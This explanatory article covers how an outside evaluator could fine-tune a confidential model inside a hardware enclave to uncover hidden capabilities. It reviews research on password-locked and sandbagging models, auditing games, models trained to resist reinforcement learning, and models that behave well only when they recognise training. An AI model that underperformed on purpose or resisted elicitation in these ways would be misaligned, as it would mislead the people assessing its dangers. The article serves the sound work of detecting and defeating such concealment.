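# Fine-tuning a confidential AI model to reveal hidden capabilities when owner and evaluator are kept apart

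## What is fine-tuning-based elicitation, and what are the two compartments?

Capability elicitation means trying to get an AI model to show its full ability on a task, so that a test does not understate it. Much of this work is writing better prompts and supplying better tools. In fine-tuning-based elicitation, the tester trains the model a little more on examples of the kind of task being tested before running the test. A developer can do this to its own model at any time, but it becomes difficult when one organisation has the model, another has the test, and neither will show the other what it has.

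Suppose a government institute wants to know whether a company's unreleased model could break into the control software of a water plant. The institute has 150 test tasks and a separate set of 300 worked solutions to similar tasks, written by its own specialists. With prompting alone, the model solves nine of the 150. It refuses a few of the others, gives up early on some, and sometimes gets the hard part right but formats the answer incorrectly. The institute therefore suspects that the model can solve more than nine, and wants to check by fine-tuning it on the 300 solutions. But the company will not give the model to an outsider, and the institute will not share the solutions, which amount to an attack manual and would ruin the test if they got into the company's training data. The company is the owner, the party that holds the model's weights and running code and wants to keep them secret.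 The institute is the evaluator, the outside party that tests the model and wants to keep its questions, training examples and methods secret.

In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test that involved no training. They ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private test prompts inside hardware meant to hide the prompts from the owner and the model from the evaluators.

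### Why test a model at its best?

A test should reflect what a determined user could get out of the model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) defines elicitation as trying to find the score the model would reach with about as much extra work, including fine-tuning, as a motivated bad actor would put in. It cites one team that raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, equates the gains from elicitation with those from five to twenty times more training compute.

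The techniques that UK AISI lists there are prompts, tools, picking the best of several answers, and software that runs the model in loops or in groups. None of them changes the model's weights, so fine-tuning needs a separate justification. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives two reasons for it. First, someone who steals the weights, or works at the company that has them, may fine-tune the model for harm. Second, the owner may have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, and active elicitation makes this harder to do.

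The theft argument weakens if the owner guards its weights very well, as METR grants. The doctored-model argument still holds in that case, and it applies even if the owner is honest, because a model might itself sandbag, that is, perform below its real ability on an evaluation. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a kind of elicitation for each worry. The first puts an upper limit on what a human adversary could extract from a model, and the second on what the model might do once real use brings out behaviour that the test did not. An evaluator who fine-tunes should know which limit it wants to establish, since the second may still be needed for a model that no outsider can fine-tune.

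The odd failures in the water-plant test are what METR calls "spurious" failures, which don't reflect the underlying ability and can be removed with a little training data or a bug fix. Ethical refusals are its standard example. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a hard technical point, have no obvious fix. METR advises working on both kinds using a separate development set, then leaving the real failures alone when they appear in the test itself. It says these categories are informed guesses from experience that it had not confirmed by experiment. Shah and colleagues leave open the question of how much elicitation is enough because, they point out, there is always some further way to improve a model at a task.

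Regulators have started to ask for this work. According to *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, and fine-tuning is one of the examples. The report compares eight developers, few of which reported anything like fine-tuning. The closest examples are "custom post-training" for OpenAI's GPT-5 and tests by Anthropic and OpenAI on versions of their models without the usual training to refuse. The report found no mention of elicitation for five of the eight developers.

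### What happens when a model is trained

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to turn a text into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). The base weights are the weights before the evaluation's fine-tuning begins. The architecture specifies how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how they are connected.

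Training uses a measure of error called the loss. Suppose the next token in one of the institute's worked solutions is "valve", and the model gave "valve" a probability of 0.02. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, used to work out how to change the weights to reduce the loss. In the simplest scheme, each weight *w* with gradient *g* becomes *w* − η*g*, where η is a small step size. For example, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.01 moves to 0.498. Training repeats this over many examples.

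Practical training software also stores information about past gradients. Adam, a common method, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages are the optimizer state. If a weight's gradient has pointed the same way for fifty steps, the averages still reflect that at step fifty-one. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some moment, often with the optimizer state, so a run that crashes at step 900 can resume from a checkpoint saved at step 800.

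An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the software trains while the base weights stay fixed. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix *W*, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the model then computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner width of 8, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. An adapter is therefore far easier to store, move or delete than a full set of weights, but it is of little use without its base weights.

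Two training methods matter here. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked examples, called demonstrations. The "valve" calculation above is one small piece of this process. The institute's 300 solutions are on-distribution demonstrations, meaning they come from the same kind of task as the test. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and training adjusts it according to their scores. For example, if the model makes eight attempts on a simulated plant and a grader finds that two succeeded, the update makes attempts like those two more likely. For this method, the evaluator supplies tasks and a grader instead of solutions.

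Opinion has varied on whether to use supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Safety Cases* (2024) described supervised fine-tuning as the gold standard for arguing that a model lacks an ability, and reinforcement learning as less reliable because it does not directly reward intelligent exploration. It also listed ways supervised fine-tuning can fail, including when there are too few examples or when the model could do the task in a different way from the one demonstrated. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, used reinforcement learning when OpenAI wanted to draw the maximum biological ability out of its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. An arrangement between owner and evaluator probably has to allow for both methods.

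Either kind of training computes the gradient from both the evaluator's material and the owner's weights. Ordinary training software needs both in readable form in the same computation, so the two parties cannot simply each keep their part on their own premises.

### Enclave, attestation, compartment

An enclave is a hardware-protected environment whose memory is encrypted so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Trask and colleagues explain that the chip makes a new encryption key each time an enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Someone who removed the memory modules would find only scrambled data. This protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer not colluding, and on the secrets inside the chip not having leaked.

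Attestation is a report, signed by the hardware, that identifies the software an enclave has loaded. The report contains hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single line of the code. Before sending in any data, each party checks the signature, checks that the report is fresh, and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. A match shows that the software is fixed, but a party can know what the software does only if someone can rebuild it from public source code and get the same fingerprint.

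Attestation identifies the software an enclave is running but does not make that software safe. An enclave running a program that copies everything to an outside server will still produce a valid report. If neither party's code were secret, they could check for this by reading each other's programs. But an owner's code for running its model is secret, and an evaluator's scoring code sometimes is too. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. Such a list would include adding two arrays of numbers but not opening a network connection.

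A compartment is an isolated part of the enclave workload that holds one party's code and data and communicates only through approved channels. In the water-plant case, the owner's compartment would hold the model and the software that runs it, and the evaluator's would hold the tasks, solutions and grader. Anything that leaves the enclave (egress), such as scores, logs or files, needs its own approval. Encryption keeps the machine's operator out of the enclave, and the compartments keep the two parties apart inside it. The owner's code must still read the prompts that the evaluator's compartment sends, but the design can keep the owner's staff from reading them.

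### What each side protects, and from what

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict using sets. The model's owner (M) and the evaluator (E) each have a set *P* of information they want to keep from the other and a set *R* of information they require from the other. Information here includes models, datasets and know-how. There is a privacy problem if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> is non-empty). The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to hide (*P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> is non-empty).

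The owner protects:

- the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to produce for the most advanced models of early 2025, and which a thief could turn to harm;
- the architecture, since a better design gives competitors more performance for the same computing power;
- the training code and the methods in it, for the same reason;
- the serving code, which runs the finished model and includes the procedures for sampling its answers.

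The model's owner fears theft, imitation and embarrassment. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that an evaluator with fine-tuning access learns security-critical facts about harmful abilities and ways around safeguards, and could leak or misuse them. An evaluator that reviews several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

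The evaluator protects:

- the test questions;
- the demonstrations, which may be more sensitive than the questions because they contain the answers;
- the graders, meaning the rules or programs that score an answer;
- the recipe: which data, which loss, how many steps, in what order.

The evaluator's main fear is that the owner will train on the test material, by accident or otherwise, after which a high score would be weak evidence of general ability. An owner that knows the scoring method could also tune a model to it. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised official test conditions. Test material on subjects such as cyberattacks could be dangerous if it leaked. The evaluator also worries that the model it tests is not the one the owner will release. With fine-tuning, it must also consider that an owner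 asked to train its own model to look dangerous may do so badly.

One argument against so much secrecy is that a model's owner can help evaluators find more. Anthropic wrote that it could have done this in an audit by ARC, now METR, had it known the auditors' approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that owners often know best how to evaluate their own models, but reply that deeper access could give evaluators much of the same benefit while keeping them independent. This reply seems weaker for fine-tuning than for prompting, because so much of the skill is built into the owner's training software.

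### Why training is harder to arrange than querying

Charnock and colleagues place plain querying at the shallowest level of access, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data at a middle level, and both full gradient access and fine-tuning with a loss function chosen by the evaluator at the deepest. The EU code leans towards deeper access. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the code's examples of adequate access for outside evaluators include gradients, and these evaluators must follow strict confidentiality rules.

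Querying a model only reads its weights, so the owner can load them, lock them and check afterwards that nothing has changed. Fine-tuning changes the weights or attaches an adapter that changes the model's behaviour, so a fingerprint of the base weights no longer identifies the model being tested.

Training also needs more of the owner's software than serving does. Besides the code that runs the model forwards, it needs code that computes gradients, an optimizer, and usually a system for spreading the work over many chips. Even for serving, Trask and colleagues found that removing Google's proprietary components was too large an engineering job, so the evaluators knowingly accepted a set-up in which they could not inspect or allow-list all of the code. An evaluator who uses a generic trainer instead of the owner's software may get less out of the model and report a lower ceiling than the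 true one. OpenAI, by comparison, fine-tuned gpt-oss to look for dangerous ability using what the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) calls its "field-leading training stack".

Finally, training produces a new model, whereas a query produces only an answer. If elicitation works, the new model is better at the dangerous task than the one the owner brought in, and it may contain traces of the demonstrations. OpenAI kept its adversarially fine-tuned versions internal, which was simple because it owned both the model and the training data. In the water-plant case, the new weights derive from both parties' secrets, and neither party would want the other to keep them.

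The owner and the evaluator therefore have to settle three questions before they start. The first is what has to pass between the compartments during training, and what each transfer reveals. The second is whether the owner's staff run the training on their own systems, the owner's code runs it sealed inside the enclave, or the evaluator runs it through a narrow interface. The third is what happens to the fine-tuned weights after the test.

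## What does fine-tuning reveal that prompting misses?

Fine-tuning a model while its owner and evaluator keep secrets from each other is worth the trouble only if it reveals abilities that prompting would miss. This is hard to check with an ordinary model, because one that fails a task under every prompt tried may lack the ability or may need a prompt that nobody has found. Researchers have therefore hidden an ability in a model on purpose, so that they know it is there, and then tested which methods recover it.

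### Password-locked models

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced this approach in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it would do so under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. Asking a model to answer as a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting a French dictionary into the prompt is not. A capability is hidden from an auditor who doesn't know any prompt that brings it out.

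A password-locked model is built to hide an ability. It answers well when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise about as well as a much weaker model. Whoever holds the password can measure the gap between the model's scores with and without it, and how much of that gap a method closes without using the password. For example, if a model scores 10% without the password and 50% with it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 46%, fine-tuning has recovered 36 of the 40 missing points, or 90% of the gap.

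Greenblatt and colleagues locked models of about seven billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers, with no password. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a full written solution is more informative than a multiple-choice answer and harder to memorise. This seems plausible, since a choice among four options carries at most two bits of information.

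The quality of the demonstrations mattered a good deal. When a weaker model, Llama 7B, wrote them, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their own password scores, however many demonstrations they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions one can draw from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations written by an earlier Claude. Even good reference answers fell short on the code-explanation task, where the models never reached their password scores, probably because they could not imitate those answers well. Samples from the strong model that each locked model had learned to copy worked on every task, which suggests that the best demonstrations are ones the model could have written itself.

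They also tried reinforcement learning. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers, a grader picked the best 64, the model trained on those, and the cycle ran fifty times. This recovered most of the ability on the two coding tasks. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked models almost never produced a correct answer. If a model gets a task right once in a hundred attempts and the software samples eight attempts, the chance that all eight fail is 0.99<sup>8</sup>, or about 92%, so most tasks would have no success to reinforce.

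### The auditing games

Greenblatt and colleagues knew which models they had locked, but an evaluator testing someone else's model doesn't know whether it is underperforming. Taylor, Black and colleagues at UK AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI staged this situation as a contest in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

In each game, a red team prepared five models, some honest and some that sandbagged on at least one test. A blue team received the models and their test scores and had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to assign at least a 90% probability of sandbagging to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every honest model. The real game, which followed an easier practice game, had two sandbaggers, named Cedar and Oak, and three honest models. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model ten times the size of those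 in the 2024 experiments. The red team had given some of the honest models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them. It read transcripts, tried prompts and looked for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It gave each of the three honest models a more than 90% probability of sandbagging and declared that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. Prompting caused much of the error. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, and found that even irrelevant prompts raised the scores of honest models. Different honest models also responded to different prompts, so comparing them with a trusted model helped little.

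The blue team then had another 80 person-hours, during which it could train the models. It was allowed up to sixteen demonstrations per test but mostly used one. It trained the suspect model for many passes on a transcript of a stronger model solving a task the suspect model had struggled with, and kept the version with the largest gain. After this training, Cedar scored higher than it had with its password, and the team raised its probability that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

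The blue team still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than chance, and it misclassified Oak, which it had classified correctly without training. Oak sandbagged only on capture-the-flag exercises, which are security puzzles where the model uses software tools to find a hidden piece of text. The team ran out of time to set up training on tasks with tools, so it trained Oak on reasoning and coding problems instead. Oak did not improve on the security puzzles, and the team became less suspicious of it. After the game, when the answers were known, the researchers trained Oak on one correct capture-the-flag demonstration, and its score rose by 35 percentage points.

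Training on a single correct on-distribution demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model, although nobody showed this for Oak under blind conditions. Other kinds of training were much less dependable. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, gained 17 points on the security puzzles after training on one science question, whereas Oak gained almost nothing from training on other tasks. The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, but scores on most tests fell too. Earlier studies had reported success with this kind of training, but Taylor and colleagues point out that the examples in those studies were often much closer to the test.

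Honest models sometimes improved too. One gained ten points on a set of hard science questions, and so did the trusted comparison model on a set of reasoning problems. A jump in score is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and they recommend that developers train on-distribution without waiting for proof of a problem. That suits the water-plant institute, which mostly wants to know how well the model can do and doesn't need to know why it did badly at first.

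The two games involved only ten models and one blue team, so the results don't provide a usable error rate. They do show fairly clearly what went wrong, and much of it was due to a lack of time and of training examples for the right task.

### Later experiments and some contrary results

Evaluators may need demonstrations even when a grader makes reinforcement learning possible. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to resist reinforcement learning can defeat it as a way to elicit an ability, but that supervised fine-tuning on good examples recovered the ability. In a 14-billion-parameter model answering biology questions, recovery took only ten training steps, with a pool of 2,560 examples. In a coding test, it took about a hundred steps, using examples from a smaller model that were filtered for quality. Jang and colleagues treat supervised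 fine-tuning as a sanity check, because full worked examples may not exist for the dangerous tasks that matter most.

A problem with supervised fine-tuning is that its results can vary greatly from run to run. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer wrongly and then tried to undo this, running each kind of training five times. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across runs. "Full" means training all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter.

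| Model | Untrained | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA, 4 demonstrations | Full, 4 demonstrations | Full, 16 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24 | 16 | 65 ± 5 | 68 ± 9 | 68 ± 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27 | 73 | 57 ± 11 | 64 ± 19 | 74 ± 2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47 | 51 | 60 ± 6 | 62 ± 7 | not reported |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17 | 20 | 74 ± 12 | not reported | not reported |

For three of the four models, fine-tuning revealed much more hidden capability than putting examples in the prompt. With Mistral-24B, the examples made the results worse. For Qwen3-32B, five examples in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning on four demonstrations, and fine-tuning needed sixteen to match them.

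On a third benchmark, of grade-school science questions, Qwen3-32B's scores also varied widely between runs. Full fine-tuning with four demonstrations averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Four runs near 91% and one near 19% would produce those figures. If that is what happened, training almost completely failed in one run, since the untrained model scored 18%. An evaluator who did only that run would have concluded that the model knew very little science. With sixteen demonstrations, the average was 92% and the standard deviation was one point.

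Niyigaba and colleagues also found that prompting can outperform fine-tuning. On two password-locked versions of Mistral, five examples in the prompt reached 58% and 51%, while full fine-tuning averaged 28% and 18%, and LoRA 39% and 21%. Part of the reason may be that fine-tuning used only four demonstrations in this comparison, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to unlock a multiple-choice task. Even so, fine-tuning doesn't always find as much as prompting, so an evaluator has to do both and take the higher score.

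Their own method trains a small number of extra parameters on selected attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. With the same four demonstrations, it averaged 70% on MMLU for Qwen3-32B, with a standard deviation of about one point. Full fine-tuning averaged 64%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. The method also recovered most of the ability in the two locked Mistral models. To pick the heads, the tester has to record the model's internal activity both when it answers honestly and when it sandbags.

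Another recent method changes no weights at all. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, edit the model's activations, the lists of numbers that pass from one layer to the next as it processes a text. Call one such list *h*. They find a direction *v*, of length one, along which honest and sandbagging activations differ, and measure the value *t*\* that *h* takes along *v* when the model is honest. They then replace *h* with

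*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *t*\**v*,

which removes whatever value *h* had along that direction and writes in the honest one. In a small Qwen model the locked value was −28 and the unlocked value +68. Accuracy stayed low until the edited value had moved about 61% of the way, to roughly +31, and then jumped. This may explain why earlier attempts to nudge activations in the right direction had failed, since a nudge that stops short of the threshold does nothing.

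Across eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about the same as fine-tuning. But the honest values here came from running the models with their passwords, which a real evaluator would not have. Le and colleagues say that an honest prompt or a few honest examples can supply the values instead. The edit failed on "circuit-broken" models, in which further training had disrupted the internal activity as well as the answers. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned two such models. On one, full fine-tuning reached 58%, compared with 27% for examples in the prompt. On the other, the two methods were about level, at 29% and 28%.

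### Do the results carry over to real models?

People trained or instructed all of these models to conceal their capabilities, and such concealment may be easier to undo than concealment that arises by itself. Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons. A locked model can follow one simple rule, whereas a real model might hold back for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. They had also trained their models to do the tasks especially well when the password was present, which may have made the good behaviour easier to bring out. And a real model might never produce the hidden behaviour by chance, which would leave reinforcement learning with nothing to reinforce.

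One experiment tested part of this worry on models with only 18 million parameters, which had to apply chains of simple functions to four-digit inputs. Some models learned the lock from the start of training, and others had it added afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. The amounts were still small, which is mildly reassuring, but such small models doing such a simple task are limited evidence about frontier models.

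A more capable model could also resist fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that performs well whenever it recognises that it is in training and keeps underperforming elsewhere, so training has nothing to correct. This would be harder if the training examples looked just like the test, because the model would have to tell two nearly identical situations apart. An owner could also deliberately harden a model against fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues mention that techniques for this exist, but they did not study developers who use them.

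A real model, however, would probably have to reason about when and how to underperform, which the locked models in the auditing games did not need to do, and a tester might catch this in its written reasoning. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues thought that models without special training probably could not sandbag undetectably, though they gave no firm assurance. Models have become much more capable since then.

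These doubts matter much more when fine-tuning finds no hidden ability than when it finds some. If the water-plant model goes from nine tasks to seventy after fine-tuning, it can do seventy, whether or not the locked models were realistic. If it stays at nine, the institute has to ask whether the training would have revealed a hidden ability if there were one. The experiments with locked models give some reason to think it would when the concealment is simple and the demonstrations are good, but very little when the model is actively resisting.

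### Revealing an ability and teaching one

Training can raise a score by teaching the model something new. For example, one test in the auditing games was tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After training on a single game, most of the models' scores rose to nearly 100%, because the models only had to repeat the moves they had seen.

Oak's result is harder to interpret. The password raised its score on the security puzzles by 13 points, while one demonstration raised it by 35. The lock can account for at most 13 of those 35 points. The other 22 might come from something Oak learned from the demonstration, perhaps how to use the tools. They might also reflect ability that the original Llama model already had but nobody had brought out, since the password only undid what the red team had done. Judged by the 35-point gain alone, the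 sandbagging would have looked almost three times as large as it was.

An evaluator can partly separate the two, most usefully by asking whether the demonstrations contained enough information to account for the gain. Four multiple-choice answers carry at most eight bits, which is too little to teach a model law, medicine and physics. So when Mistral-24B went from 24% to 68% on MMLU, most of the answers must already have been in the model. Three hundred detailed attack plans contain far more information and could teach a model a lot.

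The institute could therefore leave part of the subject out of the training solutions. For example, its 300 solutions might cover controllers from only two manufacturers, while the test also includes a third whose equipment works differently. A model that improves equally on all three could probably do the work before fine-tuning. If it improves only on tasks that closely resemble one of the solutions, it more likely learned from the solutions or copied them. The tic-tac-toe experiment would have failed this check because the model was trained and tested on the same game.

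A second check is to train the model on something irrelevant. In the auditing games, the trusted comparison model gained ten points on reasoning problems after training on one transcript of a coding task, the same gain it got from a transcript of a reasoning problem. The coding transcript can hardly have taught it the reasoning, so the model presumably became more careful or followed the required format better. Similarly, when Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak answers those models were already giving, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Such a gain does not show that a model was sandbagging, even though it looks like revealed ability, because the comparison model was honest and gained too.

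A jump in the score after one demonstration suggests that the model already had the ability, provided that the test can't be passed by copying. But a slow rise doesn't prove that the model is learning something new, since locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU to show abilities they already had.

Taught ability still matters if the worry is a thief who has the weights, as long as the thief could obtain comparable examples. If a team of specialists took a year to write the 300 solutions, the fine-tuned score applies to a thief with a similar team. Taught ability should not count when assessing what a customer could do with prompts alone, or whether the model is holding back. The institute would do best to report both scores, along with the number and content of the examples.

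### What elicitation requires of the access

The researchers who ran these experiments all had the models' weights and could train them freely. The requirements that follow for an evaluator without the weights are inferred from what they needed.

The evaluator needs to train on examples close to the secret test. For tasks with long answers, one to a few dozen examples may be enough, so the 300 solutions in the water-plant case are plenty. Less sensitive examples would be easier to share, and they sometimes work. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one area of mathematics unlocked the others, and Le and colleagues used grade-school science questions to find an edit that also brought back hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects. But an evaluator who relied on related tasks would have missed Oak, so the training has to include the sensitive examples.

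The examples also have to suit the model. Reasoning models often develop their own style of working, and Taylor and colleagues warn that demonstrations written by another model could disrupt it. The evaluator would need to know how the owner's model formats its reasoning and tool calls, or let the model write its own attempts and train on the ones that pass. Tasks with tools also need working training software, which the blue team had no time to build. The water-plant tasks use tools, so they would need it too.

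The evaluator also needs to be free to choose the training method, because no method worked best in every case. Reinforcement learning fails when the model never succeeds at the task, supervised fine-tuning fails when the demonstrations are poor, and prompting beat both LoRA and full fine-tuning on the locked Mistral models. The newer methods require access to activations or individual attention heads, which an ordinary fine-tuning service doesn't provide. If the arrangement fixed one method in advance, an uncooperative owner could prepare for it, or the model could be trained to resist it.

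Finally, the evaluator needs repeated runs, each starting from a clean copy of the base weights so that runs don't affect each other. If one run in five fails by bad luck, as may have happened with Qwen3-32B, a single failure is weak evidence that the capability is absent. Three independent runs would all fail by bad luck less than 1% of the time (0.2<sup>3</sup> = 0.008). Testing two training methods at three settings each, with five repeats per setting, would take thirty runs, though most would be short because there are so few examples.

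With many runs, it is easy to pick one that scored well by luck. The blue team kept whichever version of a model had gained most on the test itself, which is fine for spotting a large jump but inflates the final score. On 150 tasks, a model with a true success rate of 50% has a standard error of about four points, and the best of ten equally good versions could look as much as six points better than it is. The institute should choose among versions on a separate development set, then run the secret test on the winner. This requires saving and scoring several versions from each run, so the institute needs more from the owner's side than one finished model.

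## What has to cross between the compartments, and whose code does the training?

The institute can train the water-plant model many times without holding it. In an ordinary supervised run, the 300 worked solutions have to reach the owner's software, and nothing has to come back until the test begins. Reinforcement learning needs data to move in both directions. The institute's own loss function would cause the most trouble, because its code and the model's outputs have to be in the same place.

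Trask and colleagues only ran a finished model in their enclave, so their pilots don't show how training would work there. The closest working example of a divided training run is Tinker, a commercial service that Thinking Machines' *Tinker Documentation* describes. The customer keeps its data and training loop on its own computer, while the company's servers hold the model and do the heavy computation. Tinker shows that training can be divided this way, but not that the model and data can be kept secret. Its models are open-weight, and the servers receive the customer's examples as tokens, which anyone with the right software can turn back into text.

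### A supervised step

A solution first has to be turned into tokens by a program called a tokenizer, which belongs to the owner. The owner can give the institute the tokenizer, or the institute can send plain text for the owner's code to convert. The institute also marks the tokens that the model should learn from. In Tinker, each token is marked 1 or 0, so the task description would get zeros and the solution ones.

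The tokens and marks then cross into the owner's compartment. The owner's code runs the model over the text and finds the log-probability of each target token, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is

−Σ *m<sub>i</sub>* ln *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *m<sub>i</sub>* is the mark on token *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is its probability. The token "valve", with a probability of 0.02, adds 3.9 to the loss if its mark is 1 and nothing if its mark is 0.

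The same code uses the loss to compute the adapter's gradient and passes it to the optimizer, which updates the adapter and keeps its running averages for the next step. All of these objects depend on the institute's text as well as the owner's weights, but the owner's compartment both makes and uses them. The institute may want to see the loss, since a loss that doesn't fall is a sign that training has gone wrong. Tinker returns the loss and the log-probabilities, but training doesn't require it to.

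### A reinforcement-learning step

Here the institute sends a task without a solution. The owner's code has the model attempt it, say, eight times, and records the log-probability of each token as the model produces it. On the water-plant tasks, the model uses tools during each attempt. Every command it writes has to cross to the institute's compartment, where the simulated plant runs, and the plant's response has to cross back. An attempt with 40 commands requires 80 crossings before the grader can score it.

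The grader runs in the institute's compartment. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with an average of 0.25. Training commonly uses the advantage, which is the reward minus this average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, a Tinker customer sends the advantages to the server along with each attempt's tokens and the log-probabilities from sampling. In an enclave, the owner's compartment would already have both, so it could keep them and accept only the eight advantages.

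The owner's code then runs the model over the attempts again. Training tries to increase

Σ exp(*ℓ*<sub>new</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>old</sub>) · *A*,

where *A* is the advantage, *ℓ*<sub>old</sub> is a token's log-probability at the time of sampling, and *ℓ*<sub>new</sub> is its log-probability now. These can differ because the model has changed in between, or because the sampling and training software don't compute exactly the same numbers. If a token in a successful attempt had a probability of 0.20 and now has 0.22, the ratio is 1.1 and the token contributes 1.1 × 0.75, or about 0.83. The gradient and the update then follow as in supervised training.

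The grader can stay on the institute's side. The documentation of retrain, a third-party tool that can use Tinker, describes the same division, with reward scoring on the user's machine and sampling and updates on the remote service. But reinforcement learning keeps solutions out of the owner's compartment only until the model succeeds at a task. The compartment then holds a working attack and a high reward that identifies it.

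The final test resembles the sampling part of this step, and some evidence about it comes from enclaves. OpenMined, the non-profit whose software coordinated the pilots, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google DeepMind could see neither the evaluators' prompts nor Gemini's responses to them.

In the table, "both" means that an object depends on secrets from each side.

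| Object | Whose secret | Where it has to be | Must it cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and answer format | Owner | Wherever text becomes tokens | Only if the evaluator prepares the tokens |
| Demonstrations, with marks | Evaluator | Owner's compartment | Yes, for supervised fine-tuning |
| Task prompts | Evaluator | Owner's compartment | Yes, for reinforcement learning and the test |
| Training settings | Evaluator | Owner's compartment | Yes, all at once or step by step |
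| Base weights | Owner | Owner's compartment | No |
| Log-probabilities | Both | Wherever the loss code runs | Only for a custom loss on the evaluator's side, or for monitoring |
| Loss | Both | Owner's compartment | No, but useful to the evaluator |
| Gradient and optimizer state | Both | Owner's compartment | No |
| Updated weights or adapter | Both | Owner's compartment | No |
| Sampled answers | Both | Evaluator's compartment | Yes, for reinforcement learning and the test |
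| Grader | Evaluator | Evaluator's compartment | No |
| Rewards or advantages | Evaluator | Owner's compartment | Yes, for reinforcement learning |
| Final scores | Both | Outside the enclave | Yes, as approved egress |

### How large the objects are

Llama-3.3-70B, the model from the auditing games, is a convenient example because its dimensions are public. Meta's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct* lists 71 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. A copy of the configuration file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face gives 80 layers and a hidden size of 8,192, the number of activations each layer passes on per token. Adding up the sizes of all the matrices gives 70.55 billion parameters, or 141 GB.

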